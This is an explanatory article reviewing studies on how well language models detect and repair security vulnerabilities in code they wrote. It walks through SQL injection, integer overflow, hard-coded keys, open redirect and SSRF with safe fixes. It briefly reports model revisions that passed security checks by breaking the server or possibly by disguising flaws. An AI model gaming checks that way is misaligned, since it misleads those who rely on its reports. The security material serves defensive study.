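# Can language models find and fix the security flaws in their own code?

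## What is security self-review, and what is it meant to catch?

In security self-review, a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and most coding assistants) checks its own code for security flaws. After writing the program it was asked for, the model reads the code back, lists the flaws it finds and, in most set-ups, rewrites the code to remove them. This is attractive mostly because it is convenient, requiring a few more prompts but no extra software or security engineer. It is hard to say how much the review catches, partly because the people who measure it do not all define "secure" the same way.

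### Vulnerabilities and the CWE list

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner did not intend. Engineers sort vulnerabilities by the type of mistake that causes them, usually using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered list that the non-profit MITRE Corporation maintains with US government sponsorship. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), version 5.0 of the list, released on 28 October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses.

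MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines a weakness as a condition that could help cause vulnerabilities, and a vulnerability as an actual instance in a particular product that somebody can exploit. For example, building database queries by joining strings is a weakness, and it results in a vulnerability if a stranger can use a shop's search box to read the customer table. Many disagreements about whether a piece of code is secure arise from this distinction, because a reviewer can spot the weakness in a line without knowing whether an attacker can ever reach that line.

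### Three flaws and their safe versions

Programs request data from databases in a language called SQL. The Python code below looks up items that belong to the current user. Its unsafe version pastes the user's search term directly into the SQL query.

```python
# Unsafe: the search term becomes part of the SQL text
query = ("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + user
         + "' AND name = '" + term + "'")
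rows = db.execute(query)

# Safe: the SQL text is fixed and the values travel separately
rows = db.execute(
    "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ? AND name = ?",
    (user, term))
```

MITRE's *CWE-89*, the catalogue entry for SQL injection, describes an attack in which someone searches for something like `x' OR 'a'='a`. The first apostrophe closes the quotation early, and the database treats the rest as another condition. Since "a" always equals "a", the database returns every item, regardless of owner. An attacker can use the same method to change or delete data, and sometimes to log in as another user. In the safe version, the question marks stand in for the values, so the database never interprets the search term as SQL. SQL injection is old and well understood, but it ranked second among the most dangerous weaknesses of 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of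 Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities*.

A C program has to request memory by the byte, and the size calculation can go wrong.

```c
/* Unsafe: the multiplication can wrap around */
table = malloc(count * sizeof(struct image));

/* Safe: refuse any count whose product does not fit */
if (count > SIZE_MAX / sizeof(struct image)) {
    return NULL;
}
table = malloc(count * sizeof(struct image));
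```

Computers store sizes in a fixed number of bits, and when a product is too large, they keep only the remainder. MITRE's *CWE-680*, the entry for this chain of errors, has an example with image records of about 10 kB. Suppose each record takes 10,240 bytes on a machine with 32-bit sizes. For 419,431 records, the true product is 4,294,973,440, which is 6,144 more than 2³², the point where 32-bit sizes wrap around to zero. The program therefore receives only 6,144 bytes of memory, too few for a single record, and then writes hundreds of thousands of records, running past the end of that memory. An attacker who controls the count can crash the program or, with more skill, make it run their own code.

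On a machine with 64-bit sizes, the count would have to reach about 1.8 quadrillion before the same thing happened. So whether the unsafe line is dangerous or practically harmless depends on the machine and on who chooses the count, and the line shows neither. The division check in the safe version follows the C coding standard from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI). A programmer could instead use `calloc`, which takes the count and the record size separately. That works with a modern library, but SEI warns that some older versions did the same unchecked multiplication internally.

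The last example is a secret in the wrong place. Many web services give a logged-in user a token signed with a secret key, so they can later check that they issued it.

```python
# Unsafe: anyone who can read the source has the key
key = "9f2c1e7ab04d5586"
token = sign(user_id, key)

# Safe: the program fetches the key from protected storage
key = secret_store.get("signing-key")
token = sign(user_id, key)
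```

Anyone who sees the source, such as a former employee or a visitor to an accidentally public repository, can sign tokens and pass as any user, including the administrator. MITRE classifies keys of this kind as *CWE-321*, under the broader CWE-798, hard-coded credentials. It recommends keeping such credentials outside the code, in an encrypted file or database that outsiders cannot read. If the old key has already leaked, rewriting the program is not enough. The owner must also issue a new key, because whoever copied the old one still has it.

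All of these mistakes turn up in code that language models write. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (Basic and Giaretta, 2024) is a literature review whose 2026 version covers 102 studies. Of these, 21 named specific vulnerabilities in model-written code, and 17 of those 21 reported injection flaws. The review does not compare how often the flaws occur, because the studies used different tasks and set-ups. The studies also date back as far as 2021, so the review does not establish which flaws current coding agents leave behind.

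### The generate, critique and revise loop

Self-review usually runs as a loop:

1. The model receives a task and writes a program.
2. The same model receives the task and the program, with an instruction to list any security vulnerabilities and explain how to fix them.
3. If the critique lists nothing, or the loop has reached its limit of rounds, the current program is the final one.
4. Otherwise the model receives the program together with the critique, writes a new version, and the loop goes back to step 2.

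A good run on the SQL example would be short. In its critique, the model would identify the line that joins the search term to the query and recommend placeholders. It would then make the change and find nothing more to fix in the next critique.

The generic version of this loop comes from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. They wrote it as two alternating steps, where *x* is the task, *yₜ* the draft after *t* revisions and *fbₜ* the feedback on that draft:

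*fbₜ* = *M*(*p*_feedback ‖ *x* ‖ *yₜ*)

*yₜ₊₁* = *M*(*p*_refine ‖ *x* ‖ *y₀* ‖ *fb₀* ‖ … ‖ *yₜ* ‖ *fbₜ*)

The bars mean that the program joins the pieces of text end to end, and each *p* is a prompt containing a few worked examples. *M* is the same model in both lines, with no additional training. In the second line, the model also receives all earlier drafts and feedback, to discourage it from repeating mistakes it has already corrected.

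Madaan and colleagues tested the loop with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks, allowing at most four rounds. It improved results by an average of about 20 percentage points over a single attempt. None of the tasks concerned security. The closest was making slow programs faster, where the loop raised the share of programs GPT-4 optimised from 27.3% to 36.0%. On that task, ChatGPT scored 27.5% when its feedback named a concrete problem and a remedy, 26.0% with generic advice to improve efficiency, and 24.8% with no feedback.

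Mathematics is probably the most informative of the seven tasks for security, and the loop barely helped there. GPT-4's score rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. The critique step was the problem, as ChatGPT responded that everything looked good in 94% of cases. A wrong step is hard to notice in a tidy-looking solution. When an outside source could identify wrong answers, the gains rose to 5 points or more.

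A vulnerability is more like that wrong step than like a slow program, because it may occupy a single line of code that reads well and works as intended. The stopping rule in step 3 is therefore the weak point of the procedure, since the loop ends on an empty critique whether the program is secure or the model missed the flaw.

### Finding, fixing and where the feedback comes from

The self-review loop combines two tasks, detection and repair, and a model can fail at either. Detection means noticing that a vulnerability exists, and repair means changing the code to remove it. Basic and Giaretta review the two tasks separately, then review studies that combine them.

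A model can correctly detect a flaw but damage the program when repairing it. For example, it might spot the SQL injection above and respond by deleting apostrophes from whatever the user types. MITRE notes that this kind of filter may reduce the risk, but a customer named O'Reilly would be recorded under the wrong name. In principle, a model could also remove a flaw it never noticed by rewriting the whole program for some other reason.

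The other useful distinction is between internal feedback, which comes from the model itself, and external feedback, such as an alert from a scanning tool, a failed test or a crash. Strictly speaking, self-review uses only internal feedback. Self-repair, where the model rewrites its own code to remove a vulnerability, can start from either.

Most external feedback on security comes from tools that long predate language models. A static analyzer searches source code for vulnerabilities without running it. Bandit, which handles Python, and Semgrep mainly look for risky patterns, while CodeQL also traces how data moves through a program. These tools are designed to find flaws like the SQL query built by joining strings. A secret scanner looks for passwords, keys and tokens in code, typically by their format, and would be the best suited to finding the signing key.

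A run-time security test starts the program and attacks it, for instance by sending the search term with the stray apostrophe and checking whether other people's items come back. For C programs, a tool called AddressSanitizer adds memory checks during compilation and reports an error when the running program writes where it should not. MITRE points out that this works only if somebody supplies an input that reaches the faulty code, and that the report describes the bad write, not the multiplication that led to it. Most run-time tests would miss the signing key, because the program that contains it works as designed.

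### How studies keep score

Suppose a model reviews 100 programs, of which 40 really are vulnerable, and flags 36.

| | Vulnerable | Secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 48 | 64 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Recall is the share of vulnerable programs that the check flags, here 24 of 40, or 60%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 24 of 36, or 67%. The false-alarm rate is the share of secure programs that the check wrongly flags, 12 of 60, or 20%. Some studies count individual vulnerabilities instead of programs, which is stricter because a reviewer that finds one of two flaws in a program gets credit for only half of them, rather than for the whole program.

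Precision depends on how common vulnerabilities are in the sample. A check that flagged programs at random would have a precision of about 40% here, so that is the baseline for the 67%. If only 10 of the 100 programs were vulnerable and the check kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, it would raise 6 correct flags and 18 wrong ones, and its precision would fall to 25%. Recall alone can also be misleading, since a model that calls every program vulnerable has perfect recall.

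The most informative measure of repair is the functional-and-secure rate, the share of tasks whose program both works and passes the security check. Counting security alone rewards broken programs. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem on BaxBench, a set of web-server tasks. Some revisions changed the network address on which the server listened, which made the attacks fail but also left the application unreachable.

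### Who decides what is really vulnerable

Calculating any figure in the table requires knowing which 40 programs are vulnerable. Researchers call the source of this information the oracle. It can be a set of security tests, a working exploit, a panel of experts, a static analyzer or another language model.

Methods of checking code for vulnerabilities fail in different ways. A successful exploit is close to proof that a vulnerability exists, but a failed one shows only that this particular attack did not work. Tests cover only the attacks that the people who wrote them thought of. An analyzer flags code that matches its patterns, whether or not anyone can exploit it, and misses flaws that match none of them. A language model can judge a program in context, but it may make the same mistakes as the model being tested.

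A study's conclusion can depend on how it decides which programs are secure. Lunghi and colleagues gave static analyzers' alerts to three models (Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash) and measured the results on RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks, in two ways. When they used the analyzers to judge security, the share of working programs without an alert rose significantly in all 12 comparisons. When they used a language model (GPT-5.1) instead, only 2 of the 12 comparisons showed a significant gain.

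For one method with Qwen2.5-72B, the two measures moved in opposite directions, so a researcher using only the analyzers would have reported a large improvement. The share of programs that worked and raised no analyzer alert rose from 19.2% to 44.3%, while the share that worked and satisfied the judge fell from 34.7% to 30.6%.

If a model revises its code until an analyzer reports no flaws, the same analyzer will give the result a good grade, whether the model removed the vulnerability, disguised it, or left another that the analyzer cannot detect. Self-review has a similar problem when the model that wrote the code, or a closely related one, also grades it. The grader may well miss a flaw that the review missed, and the program will then be counted as secure.

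Human experts can also disagree about whether code is secure. To validate their judge, Lunghi and colleagues had two software engineers, with eight and seven years of experience, label the same 50 programs independently. The engineers agreed with each other on 66% of the programs, while the judge agreed with one of them on 74% and the other on 72%. The engineers disagreed mostly because one was stricter, considering only 17 of the programs secure (34%) while the other considered 30 secure (60%). That gap of 26 points is nearly twice the largest improvement (13.7 points) that any method achieved in the functional-and-secure rate on those tasks.

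## How often does a model recognise the vulnerabilities in its own code?

In the published experiments, models flagged between 7% and 100% of their own vulnerable programs. Much of that spread comes from how researchers set up the test. Some told the model which flaw to look for. Others showed it only vulnerable programs, so a model that flagged every program would score 100%. The false-alarm rate would reveal such a model, but readers often have to calculate it from the published counts.

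### When the prompt names the suspected flaw

Gong, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Serve as End-to-End Secure Code Agents*, had four models write Python programs, then asked two of the models to look for flaws in those programs. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Code Llama-70B and CodeGeeX2 each completed 121 unfinished programs from SecurityEval, giving 484 in total. Each task was prone to one particular CWE weakness, and CodeQL, Bandit and a panel of human reviewers checked each finished program for it. At least one of the three found the weakness in 369 programs (76.2%), which the study counted as vulnerable.

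The review prompt included the number and definition of the suspected CWE and required a one-word answer, True or False. In preliminary tests Code Llama and CodeGeeX2 often gave nonsensical answers, so only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reviewed the full set of 484 programs. GPT-3.5's answers matched the oracle's on 43.6% of the programs and GPT-4's on 74.6%.

Gong and colleagues take the second figure as evidence that GPT-4 is much better at analysing code, though still not reliable. However, answering "True" every time would have scored 76.2%. Of the 121 programs GPT-4 had written itself, 91 were vulnerable. It judged 90 of the 121 correctly, one fewer than if it had answered "True" for all of them.

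At least 108 of GPT-4's 123 errors were vulnerable programs that it passed as secure, although Gong and colleagues blame the poor results mainly on false alarms. They count 15 false alarms among GPT-4's answers, which is an upper limit because they treated a program as secure whenever the human reviewers had passed it, even if Bandit had not. These figures put GPT-4's recall at about 70%, and the same calculation gives about 31% for GPT-3.5.

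The paper also reports false positive rates of 4.3% for GPT-3.5 and 3.1% for GPT-4, which it calls unacceptably high. These rates look low because they are percentages of all 484 programs. As percentages of the 115 programs that were secure, they are about 18% and 13%.

GPT-4 did better than its accuracy suggests. It flagged about 70% of the vulnerable programs and 13% of the secure ones, so its answers helped distinguish the two. Calling every program vulnerable would have been more accurate only because so few programs were secure. GPT-3.5 flagged 31% of the vulnerable programs and 18% of the secure ones, so it could barely tell them apart.

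These rates pool code from all four writers. GPT-4's accuracy on its own programs was 74.4%, almost the same as overall, but the published counts only narrow its recall on them to between 66% and 82%.

It is unclear whether the test overstated the models' ability. Naming the CWE gave them a large hint, since a model reviewing its own code in practice is not told which of several hundred weaknesses to look for. But requiring a one-word answer left no room to reason through the code, which may explain some of GPT-4's misses.

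### Open review of programs known to be vulnerable

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave no such hint when they asked each model for a security review of its own vulnerable programs. Five models had each answered 50 prompts for security-sensitive code in C or Python, producing 250 programs in total.

To decide which were vulnerable, Blain and Noiseux used COBALT, a tool from the company they founded. It first searches for suspicious patterns, then translates some of them into logical formulas for Z3, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. For the memory calculation `malloc(n * sizeof(T))`, Z3 looks for a 32-bit *n* that gives a product smaller than *n*. One such value is *n* = 2³⁰ + 1, for which a program storing four-byte integers would request only four bytes.

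COBALT flagged 162 programs, and Z3 found such a value for 90 of them, 68 in C and 22 in Python. One review timed out, which left 89 programs.

| Model | Own vulnerable programs flagged |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17 of 17 (100%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 of 18 (78%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| Total | 70 of 89 (79%) |

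A rate of 79% is impressive for flaws that static analyzers almost entirely missed, but it is hard to interpret because Blain and Noiseux included no secure programs, so there is no false-alarm rate. Mistral Large could have earned its perfect score by reviewing well or by calling every program vulnerable. The groups are also small, so a single program changes a model's rate by five or six points.

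They also don't state the wording of the review prompt or the rule for scoring the answers. They count 70 programs as "correctly identified as vulnerable", but it is unclear whether the model had to point to the overflow. A short C program usually contains something to criticise, so the model might have earned a point for reporting a missing check on the return value of `malloc` without mentioning the multiplication.

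The oracle could also be too strict in some cases, so some of the 19 supposed misses may have been defensible answers. Z3 shows that the multiplication wraps for some 32-bit *n*, but not whether an attacker can choose that *n* in the finished program. Blain and Noiseux built attacks or test programs for seven representative findings and confirmed six, but they picked those seven themselves.

### What happens when secure programs are included

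*Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (Mou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents CoV-Eval, a benchmark that includes secure programs as well as vulnerable ones. Twenty models each completed 324 unfinished programs and then reviewed their own results. Mou and colleagues checked these reviews against verdicts from VC-Judge, a version of LLaMA3-8B they had trained to judge whether a program contains a given type of vulnerability.

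They single out LLaMA3-8B and InternLM2-7B for "excellent self-detection capabilities", with recall of about 92%. Judging by the numbers, these two small models flagged code selectively rather than flagging nearly everything.

VC-Judge classified 239 of LLaMA3-8B's 324 programs as secure and 85 as vulnerable. The published recall of 92.05% matches 220 programs out of 239, but no whole number out of 85. The recall column therefore seems to show the share of *secure* programs that the model correctly passed, and the figures for all 20 models fit that reading. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since Mou and colleagues do not describe the column this way, but it is hard to see what else would produce 20 matches.

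The published accuracy then gives the rest. LLaMA3-8B judged 238 programs correctly in total. If 220 of those were secure, it caught only 18 of the 85 vulnerable ones. The same calculation for seven of the models gives:

| Model | Published "recall" | Vulnerable programs flagged | Secure programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 92.3% | 25 of 89 (28%) | 18 of 235 (8%) |
| LLaMA3-8B | 92.1% | 18 of 85 (21%) | 19 of 239 (8%) |
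| Mistral-7B | 88.0% | 27 of 91 (30%) | 28 of 233 (12%) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 77.1% | 51 of 84 (61%) | 55 of 240 (23%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.3% | 66 of 81 (81%) | 65 of 243 (27%) |
| GPT-4o | 63.1% | 68 of 88 (77%) | 87 of 236 (37%) |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.9% | 102 of 103 (99%) | 219 of 221 (99%) |

On this reading, the two models that Mou and colleagues praise were lenient reviewers that missed most of the vulnerabilities in their own code. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, apparently among the worst, flagged nearly everything. GPT-4 Turbo was probably the most useful of the seven models. It caught four in five vulnerable programs but also flagged more than a quarter of the secure ones.

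VC-Judge's mistakes affect all of these rates. Mou and colleagues found that it agreed with human annotators on 78% of programs from the original tasks and 74% of those from the more complex tasks, which make up most of the set. A flawless reviewer would therefore agree with VC-Judge only about three quarters of the time, and the highest accuracy any model reached was 75.3%. The better models may well have been more accurate than the table implies. VC-Judge also checked for only the one type of flaw associated with each task, so a correct warning about another type would count as a false alarm. Mou and colleagues found other flaws in about 8% of the programs they sampled, which is too few to explain GPT-4o's 37%.

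The suspicion about flagging everything turns out to be right for another part of CoV-Eval. In a separate detection test the models reviewed 531 programs that OpenAI's older Codex model had written, 477 of them vulnerable. Mou and colleagues conclude that almost all the models did well, mostly on the strength of their F1 scores, a measure that combines precision and recall. But in a set with so few secure programs, flagging all 531 gives an F1 of 94.64%, and that is exactly what the two top-scoring models got, each with 100% recall. GPT-4o scored 94.62%. Its published figures imply that it flagged 475 of the 477 vulnerable programs along with 52 of the 54 secure ones. (GPT-4o was far less suspicious of its own programs, but the two tests used different code and different oracles, so this says little about favouritism.)

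The same test shows how much counting flags alone can overstate recognition. The models also had to say which of 18 types of vulnerability each program contained, or that it contained none. GPT-4o was right for 42.6% of the programs, and the best model, Claude 3 Sonnet, for 48.8%. So GPT-4o flagged virtually every vulnerable program but identified the flaw in fewer than half of them. If Blain and Noiseux counted any complaint as correct, their 79% could overstate recognition to a similar degree.

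*Navigating (in)security of AI-generated code*, by Ambati, Ridley and colleagues, describes an older experiment in which few programs were vulnerable. In 2023, the researchers had ChatGPT (running GPT-4) and Google's Bard write solutions in Java, Python and C to 133 programming-contest puzzles, then asked each model whether its own code was secure. To determine which programs were vulnerable, they ran five scanners and checked by hand every program that a scanner flagged.

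Of ChatGPT's 592 Python programs, 22 were vulnerable, and ChatGPT caught 14 of them (64%). It also flagged 262 of the other 570 (46%). Only 5.1% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable, compared with 3.7% of all the Python programs. It did much better in Java, where it flagged 183 of 202 vulnerable programs (91%) and 85 of the other 333 (26%). In C, the scanners flagged all 631 programs, but ChatGPT flagged only 44 (7%).

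Bard flagged 435 of its 436 Java and Python programs. Ambati and colleagues call its reviews of these languages remarkably accurate because it detected every vulnerable program, but it did so by giving almost every program the same answer. Its explanations were often irrelevant. For example, it reported command injection and web-page flaws in puzzle solutions that run no system commands and produce no web pages. In some replies, Bard declared the code secure but still assigned it a CWE number. For C, the paper contradicts itself, reporting both that Bard called 330 of 370 programs insecure and that Bard detected none of the vulnerable ones.

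The false-alarm rates here are upper limits, since nobody checked the programs that the scanners had passed, and only one scanner reported anything in the Python code. What should count as a vulnerability is also debatable. ChatGPT most often flagged its Python programs for not validating their input. This is a weakness under CWE, but a contest puzzle supplies input in a fixed format, and an attack on the solution seems unlikely.

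### Why review can catch what writing let through

Blain and Noiseux use the term "generation–review asymmetry" for models' tendency to write vulnerabilities that they can recognise. Models flagged 78.7% of their vulnerable programs, yet 55.8% of the programs in the main experiment were vulnerable.

Those percentages are not really comparable, because the first is a share of vulnerable programs and the second is a share of all programs, from an experiment with ten times as many prompts and a partly different set of models. But the 70 cases in which a model wrote a vulnerable program and then, when asked, identified it as vulnerable need explaining.

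Models can recognise flaws in code they wrote partly because writing and reviewing are different tasks. A request for a program describes what the program should do, and Gong and colleagues suggest that models mostly focus on that and largely overlook risks the request doesn't mention. A review prompt makes security the whole task. Noticing a missing check is also usually easier than remembering to include it while solving a different problem.

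Training data probably plays a role as well. A language model continues text in a way that resembles its training data, and Blain and Noiseux point out that most C code on the internet multiplies a count by a size without checking for overflow. A model writing C is therefore likely to omit the check too. In a review, the unsafe line is already on the page, and the typical continuation is a comment on the code, like those in security guides and bug reports.

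The order of writing may matter too. A model writes each line before the later ones exist, while a reviewer can trace a value through the whole program, from where it enters to where it does damage. *SPLASH* (2026), which proposes a method for locating flaws in generated code, says that a capable model has security knowledge but that this knowledge is inactive while it writes. The method gives a model the finished program with a review instruction and measures how likely it would be to reproduce each piece of code. Where that probability drops, the model would now have written something else. *SPLASH* adds that a security-review prompt alone does not separate security concerns from general concerns about code quality. That could explain some of the false alarms above, if the prompt also leads the model to flag code that is clumsy but safe.

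The missing instruction seems to explain only a small part of the gap. When Blain and Noiseux told the models to follow security best practices and specifically to guard against integer overflow, the share of vulnerable programs on the same 50 prompts fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, with almost no change for memory allocation. The models kept writing the unsafe calculation after a warning about it, which suggests that habit is the stronger influence, at least for this type of flaw and these models.

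Some of the gap may be an artefact of the scoring. A model that flags code freely will be credited with recognising many vulnerabilities, even if it is poor at telling vulnerable code from safe code. To rule this out, researchers could show the model its own program alongside a copy with only the overflow check added. A model that recognises the flaw should flag only the original. Blain and Noiseux did not run that comparison.

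A review may not reveal all the information a model has about a program's security, either. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) tests probes on five open-weight coding models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a model while it processes a program. On real, publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in Python code, the probes ranked programs by risk better than the same models did when asked directly. This is suggestive, but the probes had the advantage of being trained on labelled examples, and may have learned some of the difference between vulnerable and safe code from those.

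### What about newer models?

All the reviewing models so far are old by the standards of October 2026. The most recent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is a small, fast model from 2025. A limited search that month found no experiment in which a 2026 frontier model reviewed its own code for vulnerabilities.

*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) notes that tools built on language models now find previously unknown vulnerabilities in software that human experts had already examined closely, and says there is "every reason to expect" the same for code that models write. That seems likely, but it is still a prediction. Finding one serious flaw in a large project after a long search also doesn't show that a model can reliably judge every change, because nobody counts the flaws that the search missed.

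The closest experiment with current models concerns ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 each reviewed their own draft solutions to programming problems. This helped Codex, but Claude had little to gain from it. The proposed explanation is that Claude had already done more checking before submitting its draft. Claude took 86 seconds per task and Codex took 39, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

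If the same happens with security, recall will become harder to interpret. A model that reviews its code while writing it removes the flaws it finds easily, leaving a separate self-review only the flaws it has already missed once. Its measured recall could fall even as its code became safer. For the same reason, the 79% figure from models that wrote and reviewed in two separate steps is a poor predictor for a model that thinks at length before answering.

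*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on individual functions in C, Java and Python. The test measured general vulnerability detection, not how well models review their own code. All six still over-predicted vulnerabilities, with false positive rates between 10% and 50%.

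### How many of the alarms would be false?

Suppose a model makes 1,000 changes to a codebase, 50 of which introduce a vulnerability, and then reviews them all. Suppose also that its recall is 79%, as Blain and Noiseux measured, and its false-alarm rate is 10%, the lowest that Dahiya and colleagues found. This scenario is fairly optimistic, though the two rates come from different tests and the 5% share of vulnerable changes is only an assumption.

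| | Vulnerable | Secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | about 40 | 95 | about 135 |
| Not flagged | about 10 | 855 | about 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The model catches about 40 of the 50 vulnerable changes and raises 95 false alarms, so about 30% of its flags are correct. In general, with recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and a share *p* of vulnerable changes:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

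When *p* is small, precision depends more on the false-alarm rate than on recall. Raising recall from 79% to 100% in this example would raise precision to only about 34%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to about 45%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 4% for half of the flags to be correct. A rate of 50%, the top of the range that Dahiya and colleagues report, would produce 475 false alarms, and fewer than 8% of the flags would be correct.

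Good results on a benchmark can mislead for the same reason. In the experiment by Gong and colleagues, about 95% of GPT-4's flags were correct because three quarters of the programs were vulnerable. With the same recall and false-alarm rate on these 1,000 changes, GPT-4 would raise about 35 correct flags and 124 false ones.

A clean review would still be informative, since only about 1.2% of the unflagged changes in the table are vulnerable, compared with 5% of all changes. The flagged changes are more of a problem, particularly when the model acts on its own findings. A security engineer could check the 135 flags and dismiss the wrong ones, but in the usual self-review loop nobody does, so the model rewrites 95 secure changes along with the 40 vulnerable ones.

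## Which kinds of flaw does self-review find, and which does it miss?

A reviewer can spot some vulnerabilities in a single line, but finding others requires knowing where a value came from or an unwritten rule about who may do what. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that accounts for this difference as it checks code while a model is still writing it. The tool tests every finished statement for flaws such as an outdated hash function or a disabled certificate check. It waits until it has at least a whole function before checking for SQL injection or sensitive operations behind public web addresses.

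Most self-review experiments report a single rate for all flaws combined. The evidence on individual types of flaw is fairly direct for memory errors and mostly indirect for the rest.

### What recent coding agents leave behind

Some of the indirect evidence comes from three security firms that looked for flaws in applications built by coding agents. A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes, runs and edits a whole project.

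Tenzai had five agents (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Replit and Devin) each build an online shop, a forum and a file server. @IT's *5大コーディングエージェントの比較で分かった「バイブコーディング」の落とし穴* (2026) describes this test in detail, in Japanese. DryRun had Claude Code, Codex and Gemini each build a family allergy tracker and a browser game, as described in Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*. The agents submitted their work in pull requests, which are batches of changes that someone normally reviews before they enter the codebase.

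Theori used five Anthropic and OpenAI models to build 27 small applications, and added a large content management system that an AI had rewritten from an older PHP product to make it more secure. The results are in *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, by Xint, which shares its name with Theori's scanning product. *What Type of Security Flaws Does AI Code Produce?* (Leano, 2026) introduced them in July.

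| Firm | What the agents built | What the firm found | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenzai (tested December 2025) | 15 web applications | 69 vulnerabilities | Analyzers and attack agents, with a human check of every finding |
| DryRun (March 2026) | 6 applications in 30 pull requests | 143 issues, with at least one in 26 of the 30 pull requests | DryRun's own review agent |
| Theori (July 2026) | 27 small applications and 1 large rewrite | 434 vulnerabilities | Theori's scanner, then a second check against the source code |

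All three firms sell security products or services, and each used its own product in the search. Their counts also cover only the flaws that models introduce when they write code. Self-review would need to catch these flaws, but the counts don't show which ones it does.

The meaning of "confirmed" is unclear for Theori's 434 findings. Xint describes them as "POC-verified exploitable", meaning that a proof-of-concept attack worked, but elsewhere as "not exploit-proven". It is safest to treat them as flaws that somebody confirmed by reading the code.

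### Injection

In the SQL example from the first section, the reviewer can recommend placeholders just from seeing that the query is assembled from pieces of text. Placeholders are the better choice whether the search term comes from a stranger or from the program itself, so the reviewer doesn't have to work out whether an attacker's input can reach that line.

Well-documented types of vulnerability are simpler and "require less context to identify and fix", according to Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, in Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*.

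Models seem to have become good at avoiding them too. Tenzai found no exploitable SQL injection in its 15 applications, and no exploitable cross-site scripting (XSS), where an attacker's text runs as a script in another user's browser. According to the programme of AppSec Day Israel (2026), where Tenzai's researchers presented the work, the agents consistently used placeholders in their SQL. They often failed to clean up user input before displaying it, but their web frameworks made it harmless.

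If the framework was largely responsible for preventing XSS, the flaw should reappear when a model works without one. It did in *Security Gaps in Vibe-Coded Applications*, by Infinum, a firm that sells penetration testing. Infinum asked Gemini Pro for a small project tracker without mentioning security, and the model wrote the interface in plain JavaScript. The code inserted users' text directly into the page, which left XSS flaws throughout the application. The model was also different, so the lack of a framework may not fully explain the result.

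Theori's chart shows that injection accounted for 3 of 196 findings in the small applications but 41 of 238 in the large rewrite. Of those 41, 32 were XSS and related output flaws, and 9 were command or code injection. Theori's summary says that injection "barely showed up", which is true only of the small applications. The large rewrite is just one application, and some of its flaws may have come from the older product. Still, it suggests that good results on small projects don't automatically carry over to large ones, where a dangerous value may enter the program several files away from the line that uses it.

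Infinum also tried something close to self-review. For a third application, a site for hobby collections, it told Gemini Pro to follow detailed security guidelines and required a second AI security review of all the code. The result was much better, with sound login and permission checks and well-protected input fields. But several flaws survived, including this one:

```python
return redirect(request.args.get('next') or url_for('dashboard'))
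```

After login, the program sends the user to whatever address the link contained. An attacker can send out a link that opens the real site and, after login, takes the user to a fake copy of it. The flaw is visible in a single line of code and has been well known for years, yet it remained after both the guidelines and the review.

The site's export feature had a less obvious flaw. It copied users' text into a spreadsheet file without checking whether the text began with an equals sign. Excel could treat such text as a formula and, if the victim clicked through the warnings, start a program. To notice this, a reviewer has to know how other software will read the file.

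Infinum concludes that self-review "consistently overlooks" such vulnerabilities. That conclusion is too strong for a test of one application, particularly without a count of what the review caught. The experiment does show that self-review can miss even a small, local and well-known flaw.

### A check that looks complete

Sometimes the reviewer's job is to judge a safeguard that is already there. Han and colleagues give an example from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that reasons in text before it answers. The task was to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix supplied by the user, something like this:

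```python
url = "https://" + prefix + ".example.com"
```

If the prefix is `evil.com#`, the address becomes `https://evil.com#.example.com`. Everything after the `#` refers to a position within a page, so the request goes to `evil.com`. This is server-side request forgery (SSRF), where an attacker makes a server send requests to an address the attacker chooses, possibly inside the company's network.

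Early in its reasoning, the model noted that `#` and `?` would make a prefix invalid, but its draft checked only for slashes and empty prefixes. The model then reread the draft, decided that the check was sufficient and delivered the code unchanged. Rereading the code didn't remind it of the two characters it had noted a few paragraphs earlier.

This is a single run that Han and colleagues chose as an illustration, and nobody had asked the model for a separate security review. But they found similar results when they tested six open-weight models on two benchmarks. Among working programs for which the model's reasoning had mentioned security, between 5% and 61% failed a security test, depending on the model and benchmark. However, they identified these mentions only by searching for words such as "secure" and "vulnerable", so a mention could have been a passing remark.

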